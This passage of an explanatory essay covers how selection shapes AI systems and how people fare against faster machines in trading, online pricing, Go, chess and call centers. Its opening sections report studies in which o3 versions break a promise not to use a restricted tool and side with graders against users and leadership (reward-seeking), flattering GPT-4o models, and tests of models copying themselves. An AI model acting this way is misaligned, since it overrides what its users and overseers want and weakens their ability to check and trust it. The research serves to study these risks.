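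Reward-seeking could spread in a similar way. A reward-seeking model bases its behavior on what it believes its grader rewards, even if its users or developers want something else. This is hard to detect because the model behaves like an obedient one as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell the two apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, graders reward finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other, these preferences are reversed. The difference in the copies' behavior shows how far the model follows the grader's preferences over the leadership's.

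The team applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but then can't complete its task without it.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing that graders reward task completion | Broke the promise, believing that graders reward honesty |
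| --- | --- | --- |
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports that the gap between the two beliefs grew from 16 percentage points to 78. In tests of coding style, late versions of the model also sided more often with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. The gaps changed comparatively little during training when those other authorities disagreed with one another, so the model had not simply become more obedient to everybody.

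The trend was clearer on some tests than on others, and it comes from one company's training run. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find it. So this kind of training doesn't always produce reward-seekers.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at four organizations, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures in training make a trait more common. Variety in the training tasks may be one such pressure. A trick for sorting lists earns rewards only in sorting tasks, while working out what the grader wants can earn them in any task. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still come to dominate if the training is varied enough.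 This might explain why o3 and Olmo 3 differ, if OpenAI's run covered more kinds of task. Such an effect would be a problem, since developers want models that can do many kinds of work.

These results weaken Boudry's reply that developers retrain models that behave deceptively. A reward-seeker passes the developers' tests, and Højmark and colleagues suspect that retraining may only teach it more about what graders reward. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* argues that such motivations could eventually disempower humans, though it describes its analysis as speculative. But the late version of o3 kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed graders reward honesty, so people who control a reliable grader still have a strong influence on such a model. The danger is greatest where the grader is easy to fool or the model believes nobody is grading.

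### What customers and users keep

Once a developer releases a model, customers also take part in selection. Brennan and colleagues give two everyday examples. Customers return to an AI instance that has finished its previous job, which favors completing tasks. Platforms ban instances for breaking rules, which works against rule-breaking only when the platform notices it.

Firms also select for low cost. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, because the models were cheap and easy to customize. The charge per token in Pilgrim's second market creates a similar pressure to cut costs, although a firm can usually tell if its software stops working. Customization also produces variants that the original developer did not choose and cannot recall.

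Individual users seem to select partly for warmth and flattery. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that it had trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Early testers liked it, but it flattered people so much that the company withdrew it within days. That August, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT, and so many users protested that it quickly brought the old model back for paying customers. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when by its count only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day.

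Users' attachment kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for about six months longer than OpenAI had planned. This is a mild example of Hendrycks's prediction that AI would spread more easily if it was hard to switch off, and the model did not have to act to preserve itself. OpenAI still made the final decision to retire it, against the wishes of the users who cared most. If a tenth of users had depended on the model, retiring it would have been much harder.

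### Which of Lewontin's conditions AI meets today

AI systems vary widely, and some clearly leave more copies than others. Traits are inherited less reliably, especially when a new model learns from an old model's outputs. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes teacher models that each had a particular shade of red as a trait. Students of the "vermilion" teacher at first moved toward several reds together, but ended up gaining more of "red" and "scarlet" than of "vermilion". Selection can still act on a trait that is passed on this imprecisely, but more slowly.

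| Population | Source of variation | What offspring inherit | What decides who reproduces | Who sets the criterion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers during training | Random sampling | Updated weights | The grader's score | The developer |
| Agents' prompts | Rewriting | The parent's text | Profit or task success | Whoever writes the payment rule |
| Commercial models | New data, designs and customization | Weights, data or outputs | Cost, usefulness and popularity | Developers and customers |
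| AI that copies itself | Little so far | Identical weights | Access to computers | The testers |

Only the last row is relevant to feral AI. Tests have shown that some models can copy themselves to other computers when they have the necessary tools and access. But selection cannot act on identical copies. Evolution could begin only if the copies differed in ways that their own copies inherited and that affected how many of those copies there were.

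AI meets all three conditions in the other rows, and people set the criteria, as in the breeder scenario. But the people in these cases often got traits they had not asked for, such as wrong answers or deference to bad advice. Choosing the criterion gives people much less control than it seems to if they can't foresee what else it selects.

A small experiment suggests what might happen if people also stopped choosing the criterion. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) had a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, rate its own answers from 0 to 9 during reinforcement learning, without telling it what to value. All 60 runs began with the same model and the same prompts in the same order, but all ended up somewhat different. Some of the resulting models claimed to have feelings, one type produced hyphenated nonsense, and another called its own answers perfect. Selection continued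 without a human criterion, and its direction depended largely on chance. Zhong calls the work mostly a toy project, however, and a larger model might choose more sensible criteria.

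## People who already compete with faster machines

The AI agents in those experiments competed only with one another. People have competed with fast machines in some markets and games for years, and in a few cases for decades. Many of these machines react faster than people, which is different from adapting faster. A trading program can react to a price change within microseconds and still follow the same strategy for months. Go programs and chatbots have also improved much faster than people.

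### The trading floor

In the 1990s, people on trading floors and at desks arranged most trades in stocks and bonds. Many were market makers, who offer to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one, and earn the difference, called the spread. By the late 2000s, according to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), high-frequency trading firms had taken over market making on most exchanges. Their computers post and cancel offers in a tiny fraction of a second.

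At its height, the floor of the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) had about 5,000 workers, 1,366 of them licensed members and the rest support staff. It now has 300 members, according to an interview in Blue Mountain Eagle's *Why the NYSE Trading Floor Is a Lot Quieter These Days*.

The floor brokers who stayed seem to be of some use. When Covid-19 closed the floor on 23 March 2020, the exchange went on trading electronically. Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch (2025), in *Does Floor Trading Matter?*, compared the affected stocks with others and found that spreads widened and prices became less accurate. UB School of Management's *Not so fast, robots* reports that pricing errors rose by 2% to 6%. Roesch explains there that people on the floor can pass on information that electronic trading can't, and that clients can give a broker some discretion.

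But the exchange's rules also give floor brokers exclusive use of a certain type of order in the closing auction, which sets the day's final prices. *Vestigial Tails?* found that this auction works significantly worse at the NYSE than at Nasdaq, which has no trading floor. The remaining floor brokers may therefore owe their jobs partly to the rules and not only to their skill.

### What speed costs slower investors

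Pension funds and other slow investors were the floor traders' customers, not their competitors, and electronic trading has made these investors' trades cheaper overall. But they still pay something for being slow, through what economists call latency arbitrage. Suppose somebody has offered shares at £10.00, and news makes them worth £10.01. The seller now wants to cancel the offer, and everyone else wants to buy first. The exchange processes messages one at a time, so the first to arrive wins, even if everybody saw the news at the same moment.

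Ordinary market records don't show races between trading firms because they leave out the attempts that failed. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) uses the London Stock Exchange's complete message traffic for 43 trading days in 2015, about 2.2 billion messages, which includes the failed attempts. The 100 largest stocks averaged 537 races a day each, or about one a minute. The winner typically beat the next firm by 5 to 10 microseconds, at most a ten-thousandth of the time a blink takes.

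Six firms won 82% of the races. They did about 80% of the buying and selling against old offers but had posted only 42% of those offers. Everyone else had posted the rest, so on balance money went from slower participants to faster ones.

An average race was worth only about £2, but races made up more than a fifth of trading volume. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the races act like a tax of roughly 0.005% on trading, or 50 pence on a £10,000 order. They conclude that ordinary households needn't worry about this. It matters more to large investors, because ending the races would cut the cost of trading with posted offers by 17%. About $5 billion a year is at stake in stock markets worldwide.

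The fast firms don't keep all of that as profit, because each has to pay for microwave links, undersea cables and expensive engineers just to keep up with the others. Slower investors help pay for this Red Queen race between companies.

The 2015 estimates are hard to update. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026) notes that the public data feed from CME, the Chicago futures exchange, doesn't include failed attempts. Latency arbitrage may also do harm outside the races. *Data-Driven Measures of High-Frequency Trading* (2026) sets out to test whether fast firms post fewer offers of their own when this arbitrage becomes more common.

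An exchange could remove most of the advantage of this speed by changing one rule. If it collected orders for a tenth of a second, for example, and then processed them as a batch, arriving ten microseconds earlier would hardly ever help, and firms would have to compete on price. The present rule, under which orders are processed as they arrive, dates from the days of human traders, to whom a microsecond made no difference, and the firms that win the races have good reason to defend it.

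### Fast and slow sellers online

In online retail, a slow seller can even gain from having a fast rival. For *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2023) collected hourly prices from five major online retailers. Each retailer changed its prices at regular intervals, some more often than others, and the faster ones seemed to use software that reacted to rivals' prices.

Here is a simple example of why that matters. Two shops buy a medicine for $10 a pack, and each sells

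packs per day = 50 − 3 × (own price) + 2 × (rival's price)

If both set their prices at the same time, each does best at $20. Now suppose one shop sets its price once a week and the other can respond within the hour. The fast shop's most profitable response is

fast price = (80 + 2 × slow price) / 6

so it adds 33 cents for every dollar the slow shop adds. If the fast shop's price stayed put, the slow shop would lose three packs a day by charging a dollar more. Since the fast shop follows it part of the way up, it loses only 2.33. Raising the price has become less costly, so the slow shop raises it.

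| | Prices set at the same time | Fast shop responds to slow shop |
|---|---|---|
| Slow shop's price | $20.00 | $21.43 |
| Fast shop's price | $20.00 | $20.48 |
| Slow shop's daily profit | $300 | $305 |
| Fast shop's daily profit | $300 | $329 |
| Packs sold per day | 60 | 58 |

Both shops earn more, although the fast one gains most, and buyers pay higher prices. The slow shop profits because it can't quickly change its price once it has set it, much like the slow host that in effect moves first in Damore and Gore's model of symbiosis.

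The shops make no agreement with each other, so the problem is hard to address under competition law, which deals mainly with agreements between companies. MacKay and Weinstein (2022) argue in *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* that this is a distinct kind of harm and comes from standard features of software that Amazon and Walmart already use.

The retailers' different speeds were observed, but the claim that these speeds raise prices depends on a model of how sellers and shoppers behave. The slow shop may not be safe in the long run, since its rival earns more and can spend the difference on expanding. But it doesn't have to stay slow, since, according to Brookings' *Are online prices higher because of pricing algorithms?*, even small sellers on the major platforms can use automatic pricing tools from other companies.

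### Go and chess

In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, by four games to one. Lee retired three years later and said one reason was that even the best human could no longer be the best player. Most professionals kept playing, and their play seems to have improved.

In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues studied more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to estimate the chance of winning after each player's move and after the program's own choice, and treated a smaller gap between the two as a better decision. They found that decisions improved significantly after superhuman programs appeared. Players also made more moves that were new to the records, and these new moves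 became associated with better decisions.

The study can't rule out other causes because no group of professionals went without access to the programs, so it concludes only that AI "may have improved" human decisions. A program also did the grading, so a player who memorized openings that programs rate highly would score well without understanding them. Still, those openings do win games. Human players can clearly learn from the faster programs, though they haven't caught up.

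No human has had a realistic chance against the best chess programs for about twenty years, yet Chess.com passed 100 million members in December 2022. People learned from the machines, but they still have careers in Go and chess because audiences want to watch people play each other, just as they watch sprinters who are slower than cars. In the ecologists' terms, this is a niche difference, because a program can't provide a contest between humans, however well it plays. Organizers protect this niche by banning computer help and searching players for hidden devices.

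### Call centers

People who phone a call center don't usually share an audience's reason for insisting on a human. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, reports that the number of call center workers worldwide is 5.3% below its peak in December 2023. Of the 70 quarterly readings since 2009, only the last eight were lower than a year earlier, and the latest drop was the steepest. Still, employment has fallen by only about 2% a year while chatbots have improved greatly.

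Revelio Labs also looked at which jobs workers in middle-income countries moved to. Of those who moved to other jobs, 10.8% found work in technical support, customer success, or software and data, where the median pay rise was 7% to 13%. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. The figures leave out anyone who stopped working. Call centers normally have high turnover, so many of these people would have left even without AI.

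The best evidence that AI is responsible for the decline in call center jobs comes from a comparison with other office work in the same countries. Before ChatGPT came out, employment in call centers and in other office jobs followed the same trend. Afterward, call center employment stalled or shrank while other office employment kept growing. A general economic slowdown is therefore an unlikely explanation, but causes specific to call centers, such as better self-service websites, could still explain the difference. Revelio Labs itself says only that the decline coincided with the rise of chatbots.

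AI can also move this work from one group of people to another. Fortune (2026) reports research in which automatic translation of eBay listings raised international exports by 17.5%. In the same article, Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, suggests that AI is now making labor easier to trade across borders in a similar way. That would fit the growth of the Philippine outsourcing industry, which employed about 1.9 million people in 2025 and was still expanding, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). Some Americans may be losing jobs to Filipinos who use AI. But employment has fallen worldwide, so such moves can't account for the whole decline.

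### Missing office jobs

The evidence on office work in general is weaker. The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps workers adjust to AI, estimated in November 2026 that the United States has 1.5 million (about 4.5%) fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the growth of 2005 to 2019 had continued. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy gained 4.4 million jobs. The researchers think employers are holding back on hiring rather than laying people off.

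A gap between a trend and reality doesn't show what caused it, and the researchers mention high interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes. Hiring was also weak across the economy. Hartman (2026), in *A frozen job market means nobody's getting laid off*, reports that US employers added only 29,000 jobs in September 2026, although new claims for unemployment benefits were at historic lows. Economists told him that nervous workers were staying in their jobs, which left few openings for anyone else.

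One comparison gives more direct evidence about AI. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average, while across the broader economy it hardly changed. However, that average includes the pandemic boom, and if the AI-heavy industries hired unusually many beginners then, their share would have fallen afterward even without AI. AI may well be reducing entry-level hiring, but nobody can yet say how many of the 1.5 million jobs it accounts for.

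### Who decides whether people stay

Machines are faster in all these cases, but the results for people range from a thriving profession to a nearly empty trading floor.

| Domain | Who controls entry | Who pays for the work | Protected role for people | What people lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Securities trading | Exchanges and regulators | Investors | A small one, for floor brokers | Most floor jobs; slower investors pay a small tax |
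| Online retail | Retailers and platforms | Shoppers | None | Shoppers probably pay more |
| Go and chess | Tournament organizers | Audiences and sponsors | Yes, computers can't enter | The claim to be the best players |
| Call centers | Employers | Companies that need customer service | Usually none | About 5% of jobs, partly because of AI |

People do best where those who pay for the work want a human to do it. Go audiences pay to watch people play. In a call center, the company pays, so a caller who would rather talk to a human may still get a chatbot. Governments could also pay for human work. Irwin and Brown describe a proposal by Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three US presidents, to use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services.

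Humans still own and direct the machines in all these domains. The floor traders lost their roles to other people with better machines, and no machine kept its earnings to make more copies of itself. Most people also kept their economic roles, so we can't infer from these cases whether gradual disempowerment would follow if people lost most of those roles at once.

The owner of a fast machine can't always stop it in time. In August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, one of the largest US trading firms, sent millions of unintended orders, and the firm lost about $460 million in 45 minutes while its staff tried to find the problem. US exchanges now automatically pause trading in a stock for at least five minutes if its price moves too far too quickly, which gives people time to work out what is happening.
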